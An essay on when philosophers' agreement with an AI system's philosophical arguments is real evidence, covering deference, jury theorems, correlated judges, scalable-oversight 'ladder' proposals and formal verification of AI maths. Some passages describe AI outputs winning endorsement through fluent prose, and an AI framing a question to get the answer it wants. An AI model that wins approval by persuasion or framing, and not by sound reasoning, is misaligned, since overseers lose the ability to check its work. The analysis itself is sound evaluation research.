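# Do Philosophers Check or Defer? Expert Endorsement as Validation of AI-Produced Philosophy

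## What it would take for philosophers' agreement to validate an AI's philosophy

AI systems can write philosophical arguments, and some people who study advanced AI want human philosophers to judge those arguments so that others know which to trust. Whether that works depends on how the philosophers reach their judgements. Suppose an AI system writes a paper on the non-identity problem, the question of whether an act can wrong people who would never have existed without it. For example, if a government runs down its country's natural resources, the policy also changes who meets whom, so the people who later live with the shortages would not have been born under a thriftier policy. The paper gives an answer that nobody has defended before, and a year later 12 of 20 specialists on the problem accept it.

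A specialist could come to agree with an AI's philosophical argument in any of three ways. She might analyze the argument, look for a counterexample to its main premise, fail to find one and change her mind. She might skim the paper and decide it was probably right because the same system had settled open questions in mathematics. Or she might read every page and be convinced by the lucid writing and vivid examples, without testing the step that the conclusion depends on. A survey would record the same answer in each case. Real specialists probably combine checking with trust. Someone who checks every step in her own subfield may still take a result borrowed from decision theory on trust.

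*Uptake* means that philosophers come to accept, cite or teach a position, whatever the cause, and 12 out of 20 is a measure of uptake. *Validation* is evidence, from a source other than the system itself, that a position it proposed is correct or well supported. Uptake provides validation only to the extent that it comes from *independent assessment*, a judgement that rests on the assessor's own examination of the reasons and could have gone the other way had the reasons been bad. *Deference* is accepting a claim because of who or what asserts it. Deference is often reasonable, and everyone relies on it, but a specialist who defers to the system adds no evidence beyond the system's own credibility.

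*Source-blinding* means hiding from assessors who or what produced a text. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt promised something close to this for a contest that allowed AI assistance. As far as feasible, the judges of the main prizes would not know who wrote the entries. An assessor who does not know the author cannot defer to them, unless she guesses who they are from the style, but she can still be swayed by how well the text is written.

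### Why philosophy leans on expert judgement

Cotton-Barratt describes philosophy as looking for answers "by thinking things through, without the ability to observe answers". A weather forecaster can check Wednesday's forecast against Thursday's weather, but nobody will get that kind of feedback on an answer to the non-identity problem.

Philosophers instead weigh principles against cases. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the standard example of someone who proposes that knowledge is justified true belief and then tests the proposal on a Gettier case, in which a person has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck. In one such case, she reads the time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and most people deny that she knows the time. The philosopher then revises the analysis or gives up the intuition, and keeps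 adjusting until everything fits together, which is called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith adds that intuitions carry real but limited weight, that the simplicity and appeal of the principles also count, and that philosophers can end up endorsing different ways of making everything fit. The eight specialists who reject the AI's answer may therefore have examined it as carefully as any of the 12.

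If an AI's philosophical argument runs from explicit premises to a conclusion, a logician can translate it into symbols and a program can check whether the conclusion follows. But the program can't settle whether the premises are true. For example, much of the dispute over the non-identity problem is about whether an act wrongs a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The only way to assess that premise is to rely on the judgement of people who have thought hard about it.

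Mathematicians can get round this difficulty by having a computer check a proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. A formal proof breaks every line of the argument into steps so basic that the program can verify each one mechanically. Konstantin Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the aim is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". Once a proof passes the check, it makes no difference how well it reads or whether the reader admires the company that published it.

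Someone must still judge whether each formal statement matches the original problem, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this. The check can be very small, however. The manuscript that claims the most striking result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, but an expert has to judge only the nine lines of its formal statement, because the program checks the argument. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging in those lines, since they use the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library.

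Mathematicians have to read the manuscripts that lack a Lean proof, much as philosophers would. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, while Quanta Magazine gives about a third; on either figure, most of the release depends on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), but he worries about the part that Lean has not verified. In the same article, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University says he would probably have deleted some of these texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.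 Presumably they were read because of OpenAI's name rather than their prose.

Qualified readers are also scarce. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area of number theory. Seven struck him as relevant, only one had a Lean verification, and he warned that acceptance by the community would take time. When a system can produce a paper with three hours of computing, competent people don't have time to check everything, and a specialist with too much to read has more reason to defer. The same would hold for 722 manuscripts in ethics, none of whose premises would have a Lean certificate.

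Formal proof has also let mathematicians measure how many errors expert readers miss. The startup Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, the company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process. The errors were minor and correctable, which speaks well of the experts who had accepted those papers, but nobody could have given the number before the formalisation. No comparable figure exists for any body of accepted philosophy.

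### Proposals that rely on philosophers' judgement

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the consequences of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that even if AI systems can make great advances, society may need to do a lot of work on its ability to trust, verify and test claims that AI advice is honest. Cotton-Barratt asks what could justify such trust and suggests proofs, audits or a track record. Proofs are mostly out of reach in philosophy, for the reasons above. That leaves an audit by people who know the subject or a record of success elsewhere, and people have proposed both.

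The most explicit plan to use philosophers comes from Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect on philosophy. That would be reckless if the systems were bad at philosophy, so in *Can AI do philosophy?* he discusses how to make them good at it. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He also thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but less well than doctoral students.

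In his plan, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers first help to design evaluations and grade AI systems on their philosophical competence. Developers keep modifying the systems until they are somewhat better at philosophy than most human philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation during its training, that generation grades the one after it, and each round pushes competence towards the limit of what its graders can still judge. He compares this to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check themselves.

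The ladder works only if graders can assess philosophy above their own level. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people generally can, because they recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. He gives the example of Derek Parfit, the moral philosopher who named the non-identity problem, and says it is easier to know that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it as well as he does. Parfit's reputation weakens this example, because hardly anyone comes to his work without having heard of it, and a student who admires the work may be repeating what her teachers told her. A better test would be whether she could sort unsigned pages by Parfit from those by a skilled imitator whose arguments fail. Bentham's Bulldog reports no such test and relies on the premise seeming to hold in philosophy and in other fields.

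The human graders' accuracy matters a good deal because their mistakes would carry over into later systems. If they reward fluent prose thinking it is good reasoning, developers will end up with systems that write fluent prose, and those systems will grade the next generation.

Graders on the ladder must also judge how well a system reasons, whether or not they agree with its conclusions, as a teacher might give top marks to an essay whose conclusion she rejects. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception for answers so wrong that the reasoning must have gone badly astray, such as the conclusion that the Earth is flat. Grading for competence keeps graders from training their own opinions into the system. A high grade is therefore evidence about the system's skill and leaves open whether any particular position is right. The 12 specialists in the invented case judged the position itself, which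 is not what graders on the ladder are asked to do.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests getting from skill to truth by running the process with several different AIs and trusting them on the subjects where they converge, since systems that were getting at the truth should reach the same conclusions. Systems that learned from the same human writing might also converge on the same mistake. He concedes that the AIs may never converge, because philosophy could be equally good in a formal sense and still reach opposite conclusions. The ideal Kantian, who starts from duties, would then be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, who starts from total welfare. He also concedes that, above some level of skill, the ability to recognise good philosophy may no longer exceed the ability to do it.

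He replies to the worry about Kantians and utilitarians by comparing philosophy to biology. Enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, and some level of philosophical competence presumably does the same for certain moral theories. But biologists had fossils and breeding experiments, and philosophy is hard to check because it lacks such observations. His better argument is that people already seem to have some philosophical knowledge. Philosophers today plausibly know that logical positivism is false, although serious philosophers once believed it, and anyone who thinks philosophy is all formal skill has to explain how philosophers found this out. On the ceiling on recognition, he says only that it would be a bit surprising if a pattern that holds elsewhere stopped abruptly.

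Bentham's Bulldog thinks another proposal, which he credits to Shulman, is arguably more promising than the ladder. It starts with several superintelligent AIs that follow different "epistemic constitutions", or broad approaches to forming beliefs. They might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, and in how they trade simplicity against fit with the data. Their makers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to whichever AI did best and trust its answers. The validation would come from that AI's track record, and philosophers would not have to endorse anything.

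The weak point is the move from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, as Bentham's Bulldog admits. Reasoning well about checkable questions may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions, and a good forecasting record would not show whether an AI has them. He hopes that training a superintelligence would still produce fairly accurate intuitions, without human failings such as neglecting the scale of a problem because one cannot picture it. He also suggests drawing on several of the best constitutions, so that the quirks of one do not decide everything. Neither suggestion gives outsiders a way to tell whether the intuitions are right, so people would probably turn back to philosophers to judge them.

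Carlsmith thinks it plausible that parts of philosophy, especially ethics, have no objectively correct answer, and he wants AIs to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. On that view, human endorsement is close to being the standard itself, but agreement from a specialist who deferred to the AI or simply enjoyed its prose doesn't count, because it didn't come from reflection. Carlsmith also describes an AI that wants to ask a human whether some way of influencing people counts as manipulation, and can foresee that presenting the question differently would get the opposite answer. An endorsement that depends so much on presentation is no guide to what the person would think after reflection, whether or not ethics has objective answers.

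We cannot interpret the figure of 12 out of 20 without knowing how the same specialists would have judged a worse paper. Suppose they had received an equally polished version, also credited to the AI, in which a main step of the argument fails. If about 12 had accepted that version too, their acceptance of the real one would be no evidence for its argument. If nearly all of them had rejected it, the 12 acceptances would be considerable evidence. Whenever philosophers come to accept a position that an AI proposes, we need to know whether they would have rejected it if the argument had been bad.

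## When agreement among experts is evidence

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 would mean that the 12 acceptances out of 20 are no evidence for the AI's answer. If that result is five times as probable if the answer is correct as it is if the answer is incorrect, the ratio is 5, and an onlooker should multiply her odds by 5. If she began at even odds, she ends up about 83% confident that the answer is correct, and if she began at 10%, which is reasonable for an answer that nobody has defended before, she ends up at about 36%.

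### What a count of votes shows

The ratio for a whole panel depends on how reliable its members are and how far their errors coincide. In the simplest case, 11 judges each have a 60% chance of being right, whether the claim is true or false. Their verdicts are *conditionally independent*, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, we can learn nothing more about one judge's verdict from another's. The definition has to take the truth of the claim as known because good judges often agree without any contact. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett imagines two students who each answer five out of six logic questions correctly. They will give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, simply because they are both good at logic.

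The chance that at least six of the 11 judges are right is about 75%, which is higher than any single judge's chance of being right. With 101 such judges, the chance that a majority is right is about 98%, because scattered errors tend to cancel out.

Those percentages are forecasts from before anyone votes. Once the votes are in, we can use the actual count. If the claim is true, the probability that eight particular judges accept it and the other three reject it is 0.6⁸ × 0.4³. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.4⁸ × 0.6³. The ratio of the first to the second is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Three of the acceptances cancel the three rejections, so only the margin of five matters. Someone who started at even odds would therefore be about 88% confident in the claim after an 8 to 3 split, but only 60% confident after a 6 to 5 split, the same as after a single judge's acceptance. The philosophers'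 12 to 8 split has a margin of four, so its ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5.

That calculation assumes that judges are as good at rejecting false claims as at accepting true ones. Philosophers reading a well-written paper may be more lenient. If each of the 20 would accept a correct answer with probability 0.8 and an incorrect one with probability 0.6, the expected number of acceptances is 16 for a correct answer and 12 for an incorrect one. Exactly 12 acceptances would be about eight times as likely if the answer were incorrect as if it were correct, so that result would be evidence against the answer even though a majority accepted it.

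Judges also differ in skill. The vote of a judge who is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, while the votes of two judges who are each right 60% of the time have a combined ratio of 2.25. If the two disagree with her, an onlooker should side with her. A majority vote among the three would be right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% for her alone.

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the general result about majorities, his jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia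 of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann accept that larger groups can be more reliable but find it untenable that their reliability approaches certainty. They suggest that philosophers might treat a theorem with that conclusion as an argument against its premises.

Jury theorems also require a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes or how they deliberate. Some philosophers doubt that moral questions have such answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the theorems don't require moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks. A moral fact that a society constructed for itself would be enough, provided it did so before the vote. The theorems could also apply if the right answer is whatever people would endorse on reflection, as Carlsmith finds plausible for ethics, because a panel can be right or wrong about that. They wouldn't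 apply if the panel's own vote made the answer correct.

### Followers and double-checkers

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how a layperson should use the number of experts on each side when experts disagree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but learning that a thousand of them agree with him is no reason to trust him more.

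Goldman proved this by splitting the likelihood ratio for two people's agreement into two factors. If X is the leader and Y the follower, then:

P(both accept | true) / P(both accept | false) = [P(X accepts | true) / P(X accepts | false)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, false)]

The second factor measures what Y adds. A blind follower accepts whatever X accepts, so both probabilities in the factor are 1, the factor is 1, and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 for someone who goes along with X 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, Y must be more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

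She can meet that condition without avoiding X altogether. Goldman describes someone who listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections that X never considered, and agrees only after answering them. If X's reasons had been bad, one of those objections might have succeeded. Goldman calls this partial conditional independence and says it is enough.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replied that a dependent opinion can count as evidence. He agrees with Goldman that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he argues that the principle behind the guru case is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is correct, so the issue is whether actual followers behave as it assumes. Goldman's follower would agree with the guru whatever the guru believed. But many people choose whom to follow, and if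 they choose carefully, the size of a leader's following is some evidence of the leader's reliability.

Jennifer Lackey made an argument of this kind in 2013, which Barnett illustrates with an example about cheating in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer to a problem, while Beth gives the opposite answer and Chad copies it from her. If Chad copied blindly, his answer seems worthless as evidence. But Lackey points out that he might have double-checked Beth's answer, or at least asked himself whether she is good at logic. His agreement would then seem to give an onlooker some further reason to trust Beth.

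Because Chad double-checks, his agreement is evidence that Beth is right, and Goldman's second factor measures how strong that evidence is. Barnett supposes that Chad has a 50% chance of catching and correcting a mistake. If we add that he never spoils a correct answer, he agrees with Beth every time she is right and half the time when she is wrong, which gives a ratio of 2. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. When Chad agrees with her, an onlooker's confidence in her answer should rise from 83% to 91%. If Chad checks but would never change an answer, his agreement adds nothing.

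In the other version, Chad considers only whether Beth is reliable. Barnett replies that Chad's good opinion of Beth is evidence, but that his copying her answer adds no more. If we learned that Chad thought highly of Beth but missed the exam, we would have just as much reason to trust her answer. The same applies to a philosopher who looks into an AI system's track record and then accepts its conclusion on trust. Her good opinion of the system is evidence, but we should count it only once, however many of the system's papers she accepts.

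Lackey explains the blind-copying case by saying that Chad is irrational, so he isn't Beth's equal and we can discount him without any rule about dependence. Barnett answers with a case in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut. This method is right 90% of the time, and Barnett stipulates that nobody can misapply it. If they all call a chicken male, we should be 90% confident that it is, just as we would be if only one of them had told us. They are all rational and reliable, so only the dependence between their judgements can explain why the other judgements add no evidence to the first.

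Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. This works for blind copying and for the chickens, but it needs a supplement for cases with some randomness. If Chad rolls a die, copies Beth on one to five and writes the opposite on a six, we can't predict his answer with certainty, yet it still adds nothing. Barnett attributes this to a mixture of dependence and unreliability. Goldman's factor covers the case without a supplement, because Chad is as likely to match Beth when she is wrong as when she is right.

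Coady and Lackey are right that an opinion can count as further evidence without being fully independent, but Goldman had already allowed for that. Lackey also rejects his account of dependence, but that account implies the answer she wants in her most convincing case, the double-checker.

### Judges who err together

Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that judges' votes may not be statistically independent even when a secret ballot stops them from copying each other. The judges may have seen the same misleading witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room. If one judge is wrong, it is more likely that something misled them all, and so that the others are wrong too.

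One remedy is to hold the common causes fixed. Given what the witness said and how the judges learned to weigh testimony, the verdicts are independent again, because one vote no longer carries information about another. But this undermines Condorcet's other assumption, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Judges who are right in most cases may still be wrong more often than not when a witness seems honest but is lying. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

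The same could happen with a philosophy paper. Suppose its argument has a flaw so well hidden that each specialist has only a 40% chance of seeing it. Their verdicts on that text might well be independent. If so, a majority of 11 specialists would reject the argument only 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time, so the larger panel is more likely to get it wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann solve the problem by assuming only that judges tend to be competent, so that easy cases outnumber misleading ones of the same strength. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but only up to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If 70% of cases help the judges, 20% mislead them and 10% do neither, even an enormous panel will be right only 75% of the time.

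When judges give numbers instead of votes, there is a simple formula for what correlation costs. Imagine that each specialist estimates the probability that the AI's answer is correct, and we average the estimates. If n estimates have the same variance s² and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). An average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives m, the effective number of judges:

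m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 judges and a correlation of r = 0.3, the effective number of independent judges is 20/6.7, or about 3. Recruiting more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective number to about 7 with the same 20 judges, so an organiser would do better to have them judge in private before they talk than to double the size of the panel.

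The formula describes the spread of an average, which depends only on how pairs of errors are related. It doesn't apply to yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't show that the philosophers' 12 to 8 vote is worth three votes. The reliability of a majority depends on how the verdicts of the whole panel are related, and Dietrich and Spiekermann note that pairwise correlations may not capture this.

Two imaginary panels illustrate the difference. On both, each judge is right 60% of the time and any two judges have a correlation of 0.3.

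- On the first panel, everyone copies a single member on 30% of the questions and votes independently on the rest. If the panel is very large, its majority is right 88% of the time.
- The second panel faces easy questions half the time, on which each judge is right with probability 0.87, and misleading questions the other half, on which the figure is 0.33. If this panel is very large, its majority is right on the easy questions and wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right 50% of the time and does worse than any one of its members.

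The formula gives both panels an effective size of about three, and a majority of three independent judges of this quality would be right 65% of the time. How much evidence a vote provides depends on why the judges agree as well as how often.

### Independence and dissent

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Finnur Dellsén argues that experts should form their professional opinions without relying on each other's, even though this may not make any individual expert more accurate. An expert who trusts equally good colleagues is as likely to be right as one who works everything out for herself. Outsiders benefit because they can learn more from the experts' agreement.

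Autonomy in his sense rules out deference but allows a lot of discussion. A philosopher who changes her mind because a colleague showed her a counterexample is still autonomous, because she assessed it herself.

Dellsén also distinguishes what an expert believes from what she is prepared to assert as an expert. A doctor giving a second opinion should report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she privately gives a lot of weight to the first doctor's diagnosis. Likewise, a philosopher who privately thinks the AI is probably right because it usually is could still report that she finds the argument's second premise unsupported. A survey that asks only whether she accepts the conclusion would miss this, so surveys should also ask what the expert's own examination of the argument supports.

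Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to truth, other things being equal. He compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept a hypothesis, and he assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true. The proof depends heavily on that second assumption. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, and an autonomous panel unanimously accepts 30% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It is then three times as likely to accept a true hypothesis as a false one. A dependent panel agrees more often, say on 25% of all hypotheses instead of 20%. If it also accepts 30% of the true ones, it must accept 20% of the false ones, so it is only 1.5 times as likely to accept a true hypothesis as a false one. But if the extra agreement were all on true hypotheses, the dependent panel would accept 40% of the true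 ones and 10% of the false ones, making it four times as likely to accept a true one.

The conclusion therefore needs a reason to think that when experts depend on one another, the extra agreement is mostly on falsehoods. There is a fairly good one in philosophy, where specialists know different counterexamples and have different worries. When one of them defers, the group loses any objection she would have raised, which matters most when the argument is bad. But this is a claim about how philosophers work, and it doesn't follow from independence alone. Specialists who pool what they know may also come to agree on a truth that none of them could have established alone.

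Dellsén (2021), discussing climate science in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that, for a layperson, a consensus with a non-negligible share of dissenters or doubters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. One reason may be that unanimous experts are less likely to have judged independently. If each of 20 specialists independently had a 60% chance of accepting a correct answer, all 20 would accept it only about once in 27,000 cases, so an onlooker who saw 20 acceptances should suspect that the specialists had influenced each other or that something had influenced them all. Unanimity is less suspicious when the case is easy, since 20 independent specialists who each had a 99% chance of accepting the answer would usually all accept it.

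Dellsén (2018) similarly argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement among experts gives outsiders a reason to trust what they agree on. Philosophers disagree about a lot, so on this argument their rare agreements should count for more. Eight specialists rejected the AI's answer, which likewise suggests that specialists felt free to reject it, but this doesn't show that the 12 who accepted it had looked for the flaw.

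### Twenty readers of one AI paper

Experts' judgments of an AI's paper share more causes than most expert judgments do. When chemists in separate laboratories confirm a result, each uses a new sample and takes new measurements, so a contaminated sample in one laboratory doesn't affect the others. The 20 specialists all read the same paper, so a misleading example in it could mislead all of them.

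Hidden flaws can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose specialists accept correct answers with probability 0.6. Half of incorrect answers come in papers with visible flaws, which specialists accept with probability 0.4. The other half come in papers with hidden flaws, which specialists accept with probability 0.6. The ratio for the 12 to 8 split, which was 5 when all flaws were visible, falls to about 1.7. Adding readers can't raise it above 2, because they can't distinguish papers with hidden flaws from papers with correct answers. In general, the ceiling is one divided by the share of incorrect answers whose flaws the readers can't see. If that share were 10%, the ratio could approach 10 with a large enough panel. Finding out this share would be more useful than polling more philosophers.

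The specialists' shared training can also hide flaws. They have mostly read the same literature and learned to trust the same intuitions and take the same objections seriously. If that training includes a mistake, they will each make it independently and in good faith. Because philosophers often misapply their methods, their agreement helps to show that someone applied the shared method properly, but it can't show that the method is sound.

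Some of them may also have asked an AI model for help. If 20 specialists each ask the same model for the best objections to the paper, they may all receive the same three objections and overlook the same flaw. In an extreme case, all 20 simply adopt the verdict of a model that is right 80% of the time. If they were independent judges with that accuracy, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The actual ratio is 4, because only the model has judged the paper. If the same model wrote the paper, even 4 is too high, because an author is an unreliable judge of its own work. Goldman rejected the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people may presume experts to be independent until they learn otherwise. His reason was that people in the same field so often take their views from a common third party, and a widely used AI model is a new third party of this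 kind.

The system also learned from philosophers' writings. Suppose nearly every paper on the non-identity problem assumes that nobody is wronged by not being created. A system that learned from those papers will probably use the assumption in its own argument, and specialists will accept it because they already believed it. Goldman compares counting heads to hearing a rumour from many people who all accepted it uncritically. The repetition does not make the rumour more credible. Here, the system is repeating the specialists' own assumption to them. If the assumption were mistaken, the system would still have learned it and the specialists would still have accepted it, so their agreement on that point has a ratio close to 1. For the same reason, the system should not count as a 21st judge.

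Agreement can still be evidence despite this circularity. Philosophy students also learn from their teachers' writings, and some of them produce arguments their teachers never thought of. If the AI combines two familiar premises and derives a consequence that nobody had noticed, the specialists have to decide whether the new step works, and they can't do that by recognising their own opinions. An onlooker should therefore find out which parts of the argument they examined and what they believed beforehand. If six of the 12 had published the opposite view, those six can't have accepted the conclusion because it matched what they had written, though they could still be deferring.

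## Deference to a better reasoner and why it must not be counted twice

A specialist who accepts an AI system's answer on trust may be acting sensibly. For nearly any question, someone else is better placed to find the answer, which *Why Think for Yourself?* presents as a puzzle for anyone who values both the truth and thinking for herself. If AI systems become better at philosophy than philosophers, a specialist who wants the right answer to the non-identity problem might do best to ask an AI system and believe its answer.

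### Letting an authority's view replace one's own

The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gave complete deference an exact definition. He defers to his local weather forecaster, so if her probability for rain is 60%, his is 60% too. In general, a person with probabilities P treats an advisor as an expert if, for any hypothesis H and any probabilities P′ that the advisor might have:

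P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

This involves trusting both the advisor's information and her judgement, but one can trust either without the other. Suppose Elga has been seeding the clouds and the forecaster doesn't know. He should then adopt the probability she would have if she knew, which is P′(H | X), where X is his extra information. Elga calls an advisor treated this way a guru, a word Goldman used differently. A philosopher who has thought of a new counterexample could treat an AI as a guru in Elga's sense by telling it the counterexample and adopting whatever answer it then gives.

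Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people should not be certain that they can recognise a good advisor.

Joseph Raz held that a political authority's view should *preempt* one's own reasons, and Linda Zagzebski applied his account to belief. Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

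Raz's main argument concerns track records. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a philosopher on 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If the philosopher always adopts the AI's answer, she will be right 90% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a third of the disagreements, without being able to tell which ones she got right, she will be right only 83% of the time.

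Zagzebski adds an experiment in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green or red. The light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on 75% of the trials, which makes them right only about 63% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption and the argument from track records. She points out that a person could follow an authority every time without setting her own reasons aside, because she might always give the authority's word more weight than those reasons. The person could also do better than the rats by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong. In the AI example, suppose the philosopher can recognise two of the seven mistakes the AI makes when she is right. If she overrules it only on those two, she will be right 92% of the time.

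Zagzebski allows some exceptions. If a physician told her to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, she would stop regarding him as an authority. Lackey replies that someone who has set aside all her other evidence has nothing left to make the advice seem outrageous. She also notes that members of some groups still trust leaders who teach outrageous things, and that preemption would make the members' beliefs rational. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she extends her criticism to newer versions of the view. Hexsel defends a narrower version, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases, and argues that it doesn't leave them vulnerable to predatory authorities.

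Lackey is right that some exceptions to deference improve a person's record, but only if that person can tell when the authority is wrong. This is harder in philosophy than in weather forecasting, because respectable philosophical arguments often have strange conclusions. A specialist who overruled the AI whenever its answer seemed absurd might reject its best discoveries.

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisors and weigh their testimony with everything else they know. Jurors do this when each side in a trial calls its own expert. An advisor must also be able to explain her advice. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda is relying entirely on the word of a competent colleague. She hasn't seen the test results and can't answer questions about them. Lackey thinks Matilda may know the diagnosis but is in no position to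 assert it as an expert. A philosopher who endorses the AI's paper because the system is usually right is in a similar position. If a student asks her why the second premise is true, she can't explain.

### AI systems as authorities

Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses Rico Hauswald's suggestion that some AI systems are *artificial epistemic authorities*. On one common account, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Hauswald instead requires that the authority be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and an AI system could meet that condition whether or not it believes anything. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by contrast, Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, they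 allow such systems only weak authority in certain contexts. An onlooker deciding how far to trust an AI's claims doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she needs to know only how often the AI is right.

Lange argues that users should not let such a system's output replace their own reasons. He worries that an impressive record will lead users to assume the AI has already considered whatever they know. He also argues that an AI shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them to a mistake, and that many systems give a verdict without reasons. This last point has less force when the system has written a philosophy paper, because readers can examine its argument. But if they accept the conclusion without examining the argument, they will still have no reasons of their own.

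Lange would have users treat the output as one consideration among others. In practice, they should defer unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

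These conditions would rule out most deference to AI in philosophy today. Nobody has validated an AI on the non-identity problem, because there is no agreed set of answers to test it against. A specialist who checked for all four conditions before deferring would also add a little evidence, since she would sometimes have known a reason that the AI had missed and refused to defer.

### The case against deferring in philosophy

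The argument from track records assumes we can identify the better reasoner. As Lackey reports, Sarah McGrath wrote in 2008 that doing so is easiest when we have an independent check on who gets things right, and that we have no such check for moral expertise. People who disagree about abortion will often disagree about who the moral experts are.

Lackey suggests that we could still identify good advisors by how well they explain the subject and respond to our concerns. This might work for a hospital's ethics consultant, but it is risky with an AI that can explain a false view clearly and patiently.

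People can also have good reason to defer on moral questions. Lackey mentions someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighs her colleague's judgement against her own, the bias that makes her unreliable may also distort how she weighs them. Philosophers who have spent years defending one view of the non-identity problem could have a similar reason to trust an AI with no stake in the matter.

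Alison Hills distinguishes two ways a view can pass from one person to another. In transmission, a person believes something just because someone else asserts it. In propagation, she comes to see the force of the reasons for herself. Philosophers accept Gettier's conclusion because they find his cases convincing, so the view has propagated. Transmission is deference, but propagation doesn't always involve independent assessment, because a vivid example can seem convincing to someone who never tests it.

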